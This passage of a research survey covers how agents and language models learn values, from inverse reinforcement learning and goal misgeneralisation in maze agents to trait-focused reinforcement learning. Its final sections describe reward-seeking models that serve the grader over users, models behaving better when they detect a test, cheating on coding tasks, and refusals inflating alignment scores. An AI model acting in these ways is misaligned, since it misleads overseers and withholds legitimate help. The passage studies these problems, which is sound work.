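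Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose which environments to watch the expert in. The learner first cycles through the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then asks for demonstrations in those where the expert's behaviour should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The loss from using the learned reward in any of these environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, however many environments there are. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

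These results concern familiar states that the agent reaches in new ways. Skalse and colleagues point out that there can be no guarantee for largely unfamiliar states, because the reward an agent assigns them will depend mostly on the built-in tendencies of its learning algorithm. Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If one of those features were "this statement is honest", its weight would apply to statements about any subject. But the designer would have supplied the concept of honesty, and the agent would have learned only how much the expert cares about it.

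### The student who watches videos

The experts so far have made random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. Suppose a student plans to revise on ten evenings but spends eight of them watching videos until two in the morning. With β at 1, the Boltzmann model implies that videos are worth about 1.4 more to her than revision. More evenings like these would make the observer more certain of this. But the student might say that she wants to pass her exams and has poor self-control.

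Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward into a policy and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward at all. The student's evenings fit all of these accounts:

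- She wants to pass and has poor self-control.
- She wants nothing, and her planner would produce the same evenings whatever the reward.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and succeeds.
- She wants to do anything but what she does, and always picks the worst action.

Watching her in other environments won't help, because each account can be extended to fit whatever she does there. Whatever an agent does on her behalf, its loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward compatible with her behaviour.

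Scientists usually choose among competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the reward, and find that this preference doesn't help. A short program can compute the student's policy from the true account of her planner and reward, and another can turn that policy into an empty account, in which she wants to do exactly what she does. If the true account takes a million bits and these two programs take 200 in total, the empty account needs at most 1,000,200. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little length, so simplicity can't distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

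They also argue, but don't prove, that the true account is longer than the empty ones because it has to include a person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The true account would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Someone could invent a programming language in which the true account is the shortest, but that would amount to building the answer into the language.

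The observer can't settle what the student wants by asking her, because her answer is also behaviour. Even if she says she would rather have revised, she may want to do exactly what she does, including saying that. In practice people reject such accounts of each other, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, about what others want and how they go wrong, and that these don't come from observation.

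An artificial observer needs normative assumptions too. The Boltzmann model is one, and Potapov and Rodionov's infant agent used a cruder one, that others value whatever they return to. No practical method starts with every conceivable planner, so the theorem doesn't make the task hopeless, but it does mean that more observation can't make up for a bad assumption about how people choose.

### Values with names

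A single reward function also doesn't show why people prefer what they do. It may show that a driver prefers the motorway, but not whether the driver cares about comfort or the climate. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore starts with a list of named values. The learner first works out the grounding function, which measures how far each option serves each value, and then infers how much weight a particular agent gives each value.

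In the paper's example, a driver can take a short route through a congested city centre or a slightly slower motorway that uses less fuel. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1 values the city route at −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4. This driver takes the motorway, although it scores worse on efficiency, which has the larger weight. The effect of the weights depends on the units of measurement. If the efficiency scores were twice as large, the same weights would give −9.2 for the city route and −9.6 for the motorway, and the driver would take the city route.

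The learner doesn't get the grounding function from behaviour. If someone always takes the most sustainable of three routes, an observer learns nothing about how the other two compare. Comparisons avoid this problem, and Skalse and colleagues had shown how informative they can be. With unlimited noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour, only the rewards for impossible steps stay open. The value learner receives comparisons that also state how much better one course of action τ serves a value than another, τ′:

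y = exp A(τ) / (exp A(τ) + exp A(τ′))

Here A(τ) is the degree to which τ serves the value. For sustainability, the motorway's score against the city route would be 0.69. A neural network learns to reproduce these numbers. If it reproduces them exactly, and a chain of comparisons links all the courses of action, its scores for those courses of action differ from the true ones by at most a constant.

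The learner infers the weights from behaviour, adjusting them until an agent with those weights would visit the same states and take the same actions as often as the observed agent does.

The experimenters tested the method on simulated agents in two domains. In Firefighters, an agent deals with a fire in a high-rise building. Its values are professionalism (following good practice) and proximity (saving lives whatever the risk). Evacuating people from a severe fire serves proximity but may be unprofessional. In Roadworld, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network, and their values are sustainability, comfort and efficiency. A program generated the comparisons from a known grounding, 10,000 of them in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld. The learner also received the exact frequencies of the agents' actions, which an observer of real people would have to estimate from a sample.

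The experimenters could use the learned grounding function to predict at least 98.7 per cent of preferences between random courses of action in Firefighters, and all of them in Roadworld. Roadworld was easy because each value corresponded to a single input to the network, such as fuel consumption. The inferred weights in Firefighters were within 0.002 of the true ones.

In Roadworld some of the inferred weights were wrong. One driver gave sustainability a weight of 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the learner inferred 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. A driver with the inferred weights takes the same routes, because roads that save fuel tend to save time as well. The inferred weights also predicted 95 per cent of the driver's preferences between random routes. The error would matter where saving fuel takes longer. A new route might be better by 4 on sustainability, worse by 1 on efficiency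 and equal on comfort. With the driver's own weights it is worse overall by 0.67, but with the inferred weights it is better by 4 × 0.148 − 0.447, or about 0.15, so an agent acting for the driver would choose the wrong route. As with left and right, the remedy would be to watch the driver in a place where the error matters.

The random test cases came from the same building and road map as the training data, so they give little evidence about whether the learner could recognise professionalism in a situation like a flood. The method also assumes that agents act on their values and consider other needs only to break ties, so a parent who speeds to collect a sick child would appear to care little about sustainability. And because the weights are finite, a large enough gain in one value can always outweigh a loss in another, so the method can't represent a person who would never lie, whatever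 the gain.

### A society with one dictionary

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) applied a related method to choices by real people. In a Swiss dataset, 388 people had each chosen between two train routes nine times. The researchers defined what each value meant, and the network reproduced their definitions perfectly using only the time, cost, number of changes and interval between trains for each route. Because the researchers supplied the definitions, the study tests whether a learner can find the weights people give to those values, but it can't show whether a learner would discover what passengers themselves mean by a value.

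*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to societies whose members act over many steps. The algorithm looks for one grounding function shared by the whole society and sorts members into groups, each with its own weights and policy. It assigns each member to the group whose weights best predict their preferences, adjusts the grounding and the weights, and repeats. It also periodically collects members' comparisons of courses of action produced by its current policies, since a grounding that fits old comparisons may be wrong about new behaviour.

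They tested it on 15 simulated firefighters and on 28 simulated drivers who valued achievement (reaching the destination), safety and comfort. The table shows the average percentage of comparisons that each method predicted correctly. The first method never asks new questions, and the second is an existing algorithm that asks them but doesn't form groups as it learns.

| Comparisons | No new questions | Existing algorithm | New method |
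|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: overall preference | 91.5 | 92.2 | 96.8 |
| Firefighters: professionalism | 86.0 | 86.3 | 96.7 |
| Firefighters: proximity | 85.8 | 92.0 | 95.1 |
| Drivers: overall preference | 77.1 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| Drivers: achievement | 77.5 | 88.4 | 88.6 |
| Drivers: safety | 68.2 | 75.0 | 88.3 |
| Drivers: comfort | 62.8 | 64.9 | 74.8 |

The method that asked no new questions predicted over 90% of the firefighters' overall preferences, but agents trained on its rewards performed very badly, much as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's looping agent did. Asking people about what the agent is learning to do evidently helps a lot.

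The drivers had 14 different sets of weights, but the new method put them into four to six groups because it is designed to keep descriptions short. As a result, a driver with unusual values ends up with a policy that suits other people better.

The assumption that everyone shares a grounding function may also fail. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents* mentions fairness, which can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of the work. If two colleagues care equally about fairness but understand it differently, a learner with a single definition may conclude that one of them cares less.

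### From the vaccine to the flu

People care about far more than their behavior shows. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom, a value that few people have ever acted on, and calls the task of predicting such values the value generalization problem. Statistics can solve part of it, as when Spotify predicts which unfamiliar bands a listener will enjoy. But many situations are too personal for useful comparisons with other people, and there is no data on events that have never happened.

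People nevertheless make these predictions easily. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, a stranger to him, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because it would threaten the cousin's health. De Font-Reaulx argues that values explain other values just as they explain actions, so an observer can infer one value from another.

Take Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. The value of an outcome o to her is

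V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is what the outcome is worth in itself. Its impact on another outcome x is the difference that Miriam expects it to make, measured by how much she values x. Suppose flu is worth −100 to her, being well is worth 0, and she believes that vaccination cuts her risk from 10 to 4 per cent. Her expected loss falls from 10 to 4, so being vaccinated is worth 6. If she also dislikes needles, r(o) might be −2 and the total 4.

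De Font-Reaulx objects that standard inverse reinforcement learning would treat vaccination as rewarding in itself, an error Marklund and colleagues describe as treating means as ends. A learner that made this error might offer Miriam useless extra doses. A learner that had inferred that she dislikes flu could predict that a mask cutting her risk from 10 to 7 per cent would be worth 3 to her, even if it had never seen her near a mask. De Font-Reaulx thinks the same reasoning would let an AI predict how people feel about unprecedented catastrophes, since these would destroy things people are already known to value.

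### Where the reasons stop

This is progress on generalisation. If a few basic values and a person's beliefs generate thousands of particular values, the learner has far fewer unknowns to estimate, and every choice the person makes is evidence about those same unknowns. The idea also explains how a value could apply to cases unlike any the learner has observed, which the transfer results and the firefighter experiments do not explain.

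It helps less with identifying values, because the learner now has to infer beliefs as well. Vaccination is worth 6 to Miriam if flu is worth −100 and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk by 6 percentage points. It is also worth 6 if flu is worth −20 and she expects a cut of 30 points, or if flu is worth −600 and she expects a cut of 1 point. Watching what she does about masks helps only if the observer knows what she believes about masks. De Font-Reaulx relies on prior information to settle such questions. A shopper who picks up a can of anchovies may want anchovies or may have mistaken the can for tuna, and an observer who already knows that he hates anchovies can guess that he mistook the can.

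Armstrong and Mindermann would call the assumption that people pursue their ends sensibly, given their beliefs, an assumption about the planner. De Font-Reaulx supports it with neuroscientific evidence that brains compute expected value, so it is better founded than most such assumptions. But it doesn't specify which outcomes people value for their own sake, and one can adjust r(o) to fit any behaviour that the rest of the formula fails to explain.

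Suppose a shopkeeper would give up as much as 5 to avoid lying to a customer. Lying may be worth −5 to her in itself. Or she may not mind lying but think there is a one-in-ten chance that the customer will find out, which would be worth −50 to her. Both accounts predict the same behaviour as long as the chance of discovery stays the same, but a lie that nobody could discover would be worth −5 to her on the first account and 0 on the second. A learner that looks for the reasons behind values may prefer the second account, since it derives her honesty from something more basic. De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume on a man who exercises to stay healthy and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no reason for hating pain. The learner has to decide where each chain of reasons stops. If it always looks for a further reason, it may conclude that nobody values honesty for its own sake.

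The observer could in principle find out whether honesty is one of the shopkeeper's basic values by watching her when a lie would be safe. Such evidence is hard to get, because a lie isn't safe if she knows she is being watched. Without it, the observer has to rely on its prior, as does an agent that learns from penalties for lying. Value-to-value inference greatly reduces what a learner has to observe, but it doesn't reveal which values are basic.

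False beliefs raise a further difficulty. De Font-Reaulx imagines someone who smokes only because they think it does little harm, and leaves open whether an AI should help this person smoke or act on what they would want if they knew how harmful smoking is.

De Font-Reaulx also assumes that the AI already has the goal of satisfying the values it infers. Like the sociopaths Byrnes describes, an agent could model people's values accurately without caring about those values. A designer could train the agent on the inferred reward, but the agent would then learn from the mistakes in that reward too, as it would with any other reward signal.

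## What does a trained agent pursue in situations it never met?

An agent can learn the wrong value even when its reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

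### One maze, many histories

A designer can't tell much from CoinRun about what an agent with a different training history would pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for a general rule by training many agents on slightly different goals and giving them all the same test.

Brown and Young's agents see a picture of a small maze containing one object, such as a red cross. Reaching the object gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives a reward of −0.1. The 12 training objects combined three colours (red, blue and black) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one on each of the eight red or black objects. They left out blue objects in this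 second stage because red and blue each occupy one colour channel of the image, so the results for blue should mirror those for red. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all. For a later part of the study, they trained another 190 agents in mazes that also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward.

The test put two objects in the maze at once. It added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects, or 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the experimenters recorded which object, if either, it reached first within 200 steps.

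### Do the choices fit together?

Training did not require the agents to choose consistently between two objects, so Brown and Young first checked whether they did. They used the Boltzmann model from the previous section, with β at 1 and a score for each object in place of Q. This replaces 276 frequencies with 24 scores, which is possible only if the choices are consistent with each other. Suppose an agent picks crosses over rings 73 per cent of the time, and rings over circles equally often. Each result implies a score difference of 1, so the difference between crosses and circles must be 2, and the agent should pick crosses over circles 88 per cent of the time.

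Brown and Young hid a quarter of the pairs, calculated the scores from the rest using the Elo method for rating chess players, and used those scores to predict the hidden results. They repeated this for each quarter. In 89.7 per cent of cases, excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

So the agents had stable preferences, even among objects they had never seen. This isn't enough to show that they had values, since even a moth that always flies to the brighter of two lamps has coherent preferences. Coherent preferences are easier to study, though, because a score can summarize thousands of episodes.

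### Crosses, colours and old goals

Brown and Young measured how much an agent liked a feature by averaging the scores of all the objects that had it. Shape generally counted for more than colour. An agent trained on red crosses went for crosses of other colours much more than for red objects of other shapes. The cross was the most liked feature and black, also the colour of the maze walls, was the least liked. But an agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and liked diamonds only weakly, so even with the same reward, how much an agent came to like red depended on the shape paired with it.

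Agents trained in two stages kept preferences from the first stage after completing the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then for 3 million steps on red crosses still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. Across all the two-stage agents, a feature that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than it did in comparable agents that had never trained on it.

An established liking could also prevent a new one from forming. When an agent trained on red diamonds was then trained on red crosses, its liking for red grew, but it never came to like crosses nearly as much as an agent trained only on red crosses. It already liked red, so it could reach the new goal without learning about shape. The learning curves support this explanation. Most agents got worse for a while when their goal changed, but some that already liked a feature of the new goal did not.

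The order of two goals matters when they share a feature. A cross in the first goal often produced a strong preference for crosses, while a cross in the second goal often didn't. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

### Is it really the shape?

Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite preference, for colour over shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

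In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this result by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. In one experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the mazes it trains on. Most agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green instead, many chose the line and others still chose the gem.

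The likely explanation is that an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green color channel, because an image stores yellow as a mixture of the two. An agent that relies on green will go for a green line over a yellow gem, and an observer will conclude that it cares about shape. This explanation is incomplete, because an agent's choice between green and red lines explained only about half of the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line (R² = 0.56). Still, the experiment shows how easily an observer can misidentify what an agent prefers.

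What an agent learns to pursue can depend heavily on luck. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one combined high competence with a strong preference for a white gem over a yellow line. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history. They argue that their many similar histories substitute for repeated runs. This is reasonable for their averages but less reassuring for single cases, such as the agent that preferred red to diamonds.

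### Simulating an agent's likings

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten hidden numbers, written w, and simulates how training would change them. Ten is the number of colours (four) plus the number of shapes (six).

The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

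where φ is a list with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for each it lacks. S is a table of numbers, the saliency matrix, that controls how quickly the simulated agent learns to like each feature. It also allows training on one feature to affect another. In the fitted model, for example, training on diamonds makes circles more attractive, and training on crosses makes rings less so.

If the object is alone in the maze, the simulated agent reaches it with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−v)). Training adjusts w in small steps to increase

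p + τh(p)

where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy, which is highest when p is one half. Without the entropy term, the value of the goal would rise forever. With it, the value stops rising at 1/τ. The best fit had τ at 0.698, so the goal's value settles at 1.43 and the simulated agent reaches its goal 81 per cent of the time.

Every step of training moves w in the same direction, Sᵀφ, so the end result has a simple formula:

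new w = w + [(1/τ − v) / |Sᵀφ|²] Sᵀφ

The term 1/τ − v is how far the goal's value still has to rise. A second stage of training starts from the w that the first stage produced. In a test with objects A and B, the predicted probabilities of the outcomes "A", "B" and "neither" are proportional to exp(v_A), exp(v_B) and 1.

The method has 57 adjustable numbers, made up of 55 in S, plus τ and the starting value of w. All 298 agents share them. A computer tunes them by simulating every agent's training, comparing the predictions with the agent's actual choices, and making small corrections.

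### Two features by hand

Two features, red and cross, are enough to reproduce the main findings. Let S have 1 for red, 2 for cross and 0 elsewhere. Training starts with w at zero and, with τ set to 0.5, stops when the goal is worth 2.

For a red cross, Sᵀφ is (1, 2) and its squared length is 5. The value has to rise by 2, so w becomes (0.4, 0.8). Red now adds 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 to an object's value, and a cross adds 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. A cross is twice as salient as red but adds four times as much value, because salience is applied twice, in learning and in choosing.

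If the agent first trains on a shapeless red patch, it learns a value of 2 for red. Red crosses are then already worth 2, so the agent has nothing left to learn from them and the cross gets no value. If it trains on red crosses first, it learns 0.4 for red and 1.6 for the cross. Training on the red patch then raises red to 2 and leaves the cross at 1.6.

The last two columns show how often each agent would go to a green cross or a red ring if it met both, assuming that green and ring add nothing. In the remaining episodes it would reach neither.

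| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Green cross | Red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.4 | 1.6 | 67% | 20% |
| Red patch, then red cross | 2 | 0 | 11% | 79% |
| Red cross, then red patch | 2 | 1.6 | 37% | 55% |

The second and third agents received the same lessons. Brown and Young's fitted numbers show a milder version of this. If each stage runs until the values settle, a cross adds 1.63 to an object's value after training on red crosses alone, 0.28 if training on red diamonds came first, and 1.30 if it came afterwards.

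Psychologists have observed this effect in animals and call it blocking. An animal that has learned that a tone predicts food learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone, because the food no longer surprises it. Brown and Young note that their method closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, which explains blocking this way.

### How good are the predictions?

The table compares the method with simpler versions of itself. The figures are Kullback–Leibler divergences between predicted and actual choices, so lower is better and 0 would be perfect. In the second column, the experimenters tuned the method only on agents with one stage of training, then used it to predict the choices of agents with two. In the third, they tuned it on agents trained without distractors and predicted the choices of agents trained with them.

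| Method | All agents | Two stages, from one | Distractors, from none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| No effect of one feature on another | 0.177 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| All outcomes equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

No method that adds up feature values could score below 0.125 on all agents, even if fitted separately to each agent's test results. Latent policy gradients close 89 per cent of the gap between blind guessing and that limit. Where an agent had a clear preference, the method predicted its direction 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 77.3 per cent for the version that considers only the last stage. Without the episodes in which the agent reached neither object, these figures fall to 79.0 and 71.7 per cent.

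The poor performance of the last-stage version is good evidence that early training has a lasting effect. The evidence that the order of training matters is weaker, because ignoring order barely worsens the results in the first column. Brown and Young conclude that order accounts for little of the overall variation and that their model may not capture its effect fully. The second column gives more support for an effect of order. One-stage training has no order, so tuning on it should give both versions the same tuned values, and the difference between 0.185 and 0.202 would then come entirely from simulating the stages in sequence.

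Because the method adds up separate values for each feature, it can represent a liking for red and a liking for crosses, but not an extra liking for red crosses. Some agents evidently had such preferences, since the lowest possible score falls from 0.125 to 0.092 if each object can have its own value. When Brown and Young added pairs of features and removed most of the other effects of one feature on another, the predictions got worse. The model also can't represent the value systematization that Ngo describes, because its list of features never changes. All of the agents used the same type of network, the same learning algorithm and the same kind of maze.

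### Stopping at the corner

Latent policy gradients treat the inside of the network as unknown. Other researchers have looked for stages of development in the network itself, in a task where an agent, drawn as a mouse, looks for cheese that is often in the top-left corner.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why such an agent might learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. Suppose the two goals call for different behaviour in only 1 per cent of training mazes, and the return in each maze is between 0 and 1. An agent that always heads for the corner then loses at most 0.01 in average return. If training stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may produce this agent.

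One remedy is to keep training the agent on the mazes where it has the most regret, meaning the largest shortfall from the best possible return. For an agent that ignores the cheese, those are mazes where the cheese is somewhere other than where the agent goes. An agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum provably comes within ε of the best return on any mix of the available mazes. In experiments, existing regret-based methods misgeneralised less than ordinary training, though they didn't always avoid the problem. The remedy works only if the designer can build such mazes and reward the agent correctly in them. This is easy when the goal is to reach cheese, but a designer who can't detect an agent's lies can't reliably reward it for honesty.

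Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, followed agents through training in an open 11-by-11 grid. In a typical setting, the cheese was in the corner in 40 per cent of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. Many agents went through three phases, with rapid transitions between them. At first the agent moved up or left at random, whatever it saw. Then it headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it could do so on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese, wherever that was. A designer who stopped training in the second phase would have an agent with a misgeneralised goal that longer training would have corrected.

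The theory behind this work measures a policy's complexity, λ, by how precisely the network's weights have to be set to produce it. An idealised Bayesian learner that has seen n episodes prefers the simpler of two policies, despite its greater regret, as long as

extra complexity of the better policy > (n / log n) × extra regret of the simpler one

The right-hand side grows with experience, so the learner should start with crude policies and switch to better ones later. In 25 runs, the estimated complexity rose as the theory predicts, averaging 28, 126 and 329 in the three phases. But ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, and nobody has yet worked out exactly how the two are related.

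### Looking for stages inside the network

*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (2026), by members of the same group, examines which situations shape which parts of the network. A susceptibility measures how the complexity of one part, such as a single layer, would respond if training included slightly more episodes with a given starting position. To estimate it, a computer makes many small random changes to the trained weights, favouring those that do little harm. It records how much harm comes from changing that part, and how much worse the agent does from that position than on average. The susceptibility is minus the covariance of these two quantities. If it is positive, more episodes from that position would make the part more complex.

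In the first phase, while the agent was still ignoring what it saw, a few positions stood out from similar ones. In these, the cheese was right beside the corner and the mouse was against a wall, so moving up and left would take the mouse to the corner, one cell short of the cheese. When the experimenters removed these near misses from training, the share of agents that learned to go to the cheese fell from 91 to 67 per cent. Removing the mirror-image positions near the opposite corner left it at 89 per cent. This links a small set of early experiences to the goal the agent ends up with.

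Agents that had reached the third phase behaved about equally well from every position, but their susceptibilities often formed two clusters. One contained the positions where the old habit of heading for the corner had already worked well, and the other contained the rest. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network was using a simpler routine for the first group. To check this, they altered the network's activity to make it respond as though the cheese were on the other side of the mouse. On average, this took a stronger push in directions that stood out in the susceptibilities.

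Over the rest of training the clusters began to merge, and the susceptibilities shrank to about a seventh of their earlier size while behaviour stayed nearly the same. This shows that a network can keep changing when its behaviour gives no sign of it. The evidence is mixed on whether the network was erasing the remains of its old goal. The difference in resistance to pushing didn't disappear along with the clusters, and it was larger in agents that had skipped the corner-seeking phase, the opposite of what we would expect if a leftover routine caused it. The experimenters didn't test whether susceptibilities can predict what an agent will pursue somewhere new.

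### From crosses to honesty

An agent that pursued crosses passed an easy version of the test of new instances. It could still go for a green cross when it had never seen anything green, so it had learned something more general than a picture of its goal. But a cross is visible in the image, and networks of this type are good at detecting shapes. Honest statements instead share a relation between what a speaker says and what the speaker believes, which an agent would first have to be able to represent.

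The persistence of old likings is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the two-stage training without distractors, the old goal was absent from the maze during the second stage, so an agent that had learned to like blue diamonds never had the chance to find that they no longer brought reward. The light in the tone-and-light example lost its value only because the experimenter kept presenting it without food. A harder test would be to keep the first goal in the maze throughout the second stage, as an unrewarded distractor, and measure how much of the liking remained.

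The experiment compared one preference with another but didn't report what an agent would give up to satisfy either. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1 in training, so an experimenter could measure this by moving the favoured object further away until the agent chose a nearer one instead.

Blocking is the finding most likely to matter for abstract values, because it isn't specific to shapes. It requires only a learner that stops learning about a feature once something else secures the reward. Suppose a designer first rewards an assistant for agreeing with people, then rewards it for honest answers, most of which happen to be agreeable. The assistant will earn most of the second reward by continuing to agree with people, and may learn little about honesty. The maze results suggest teaching honesty first, or choosing examples in which the honest answer is unwelcome. Experiments with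 agents that chase coloured shapes can't show whether this would work for an assistant, but they provide a definite prediction to test.

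## What does a language model come to value when good conduct is rewarded?

Before a language model receives its first reward, it has learned to predict a vast amount of human writing, including advice columns, court reports and novels about liars. It can therefore represent honesty, which the maze agents could not. That writing also covers exams, inspectors and machine learning, so the model can also represent a grader, the person or program that scores its answers. A reward for honest answers could make the model care about either honesty or the grader.

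Suppose a user is writing a blog post about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease, and asks whether a clinical trial the model cited earlier is real. The model can't verify the trial and admits this, and the grader rewards the admission. The model may have learned to be more honest, or to be better at working out what graders reward. Both lessons produce the same answers as long as the grader judges well, but they lead to different behaviour if the grader makes mistakes, or if the model comes to believe that graders reward something its developers don't want. A model that learned the second lesson is reward-seeking, meaning it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, regardless of what users or developers want.

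In the summer of 2026, OpenAI researchers contributed to two studies, one of which seems to support the first lesson and the other the second.

### Five per cent of the training

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (remaining open to correction and shutdown). A language model wrote conversations to test these traits in 12 domains, from medicine to games, and wrote criteria for a good answer. In one conversation, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a VIP tour in 50 minutes. The change requires new firmware, and most of the robots are busy. A good answer avoids the update if possible, or tests it on a few charging robots and includes a way to reverse it.

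The experimenters made these conversations 5 per cent of the data in an otherwise ordinary run of reinforcement learning. A baseline model had the same starting point and amount of computation, but trained only on ordinary data. The trait-trained model scored 0.607 on new conversations of the same kind, and the baseline scored 0.406. Their scores were 0.542 and 0.371 for truthfulness, and 0.468 and 0.264 for corrigibility.

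The experimenters then used 53 other evaluations, which covered deception, cheating, safety and medical advice. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them and improved by an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. The model also scored higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering (30.5 per cent versus 23.4). So the training didn't reduce its software engineering ability, but some of its better conduct may come from greater competence.

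### From medicine to code

Conversations about law or engineering may resemble some of the evaluations, so the experimenters trained another model whose 5 per cent came entirely from health. This model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with an average improvement of 11.3 points. On programming tasks with no honest solution, it scored 0.400 for not cheating, against 0.136 for the baseline. It scored 0.663 for avoiding deception in its reasoning, against the baseline's 0.595. A smaller gain on a general test of misalignment, from 0.840 to 0.877, was not statistically significant.

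They also tried the reverse and left health and science out of the trait conversations. The resulting model still did better than the baseline on medical and mental-health evaluations, including some that use criteria written by doctors.

This model generalised further than any agent in a small world. The maze agents recognised a cross in a new colour, whereas this model learned to give careful medical advice and then cheated less at programming. Jagadeesh and colleagues admit that the evaluations may be less novel than they seem, because many of them could depend on a common tendency not to deceive. Such a tendency would help anyone who wants a model to learn honesty in general, but the direct evidence for it is modest. Across 13 OpenAI models, the average rank correlation between pairs of alignment evaluations was 0.107, which is weak but more than chance would produce.

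In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B but found much weaker effects in other models. They suspect that their synthetic conversations weren't good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models have less room to improve.

### Refusals and real conversations

Rewarding the traits significantly improved results on seven of ten representative evaluations. When the experimenters used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead, none of the ten improved significantly, so the choice of conversations doesn't explain the gains.

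Refusals explain part of the trait-trained model's gains on the alignment evaluations. It refused 23.9 per cent of the requests in them, compared with 13.2 per cent for the baseline. In everyday conversations, the figures were 2.7 and 1.5 per cent. Where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110. But seven of the 20 tested traits it had been trained on, and the average gain on the other 13 was 0.061. On the evaluations of deceptive reasoning and scheming, the differences without refusals were −0.003 and 0.002, so most of the improvement on those two may come from refusing more often.

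A model might also behave better because it detects signs of a test. To check this, the experimenters looked at the 16 evaluations that use prompts from real conversations. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but its average gain was only 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 on the other 37 evaluations. The difference could arise because the model behaves best when it detects an evaluation, or because real conversations offered less room for improvement.

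### Pushing the model back

The experimenters next tried to undo the training. In one test, they told both models to play an overconfident medical adviser who leaves out important facts. The baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt that asked for a careful adviser raised both models' scores by about 0.09. The training therefore made the model harder to push towards bad advice but no harder to push towards good advice.

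In the other test, they trained models further on bad medical advice. The table shows how far the scores fell.

| Evaluation | Model without reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
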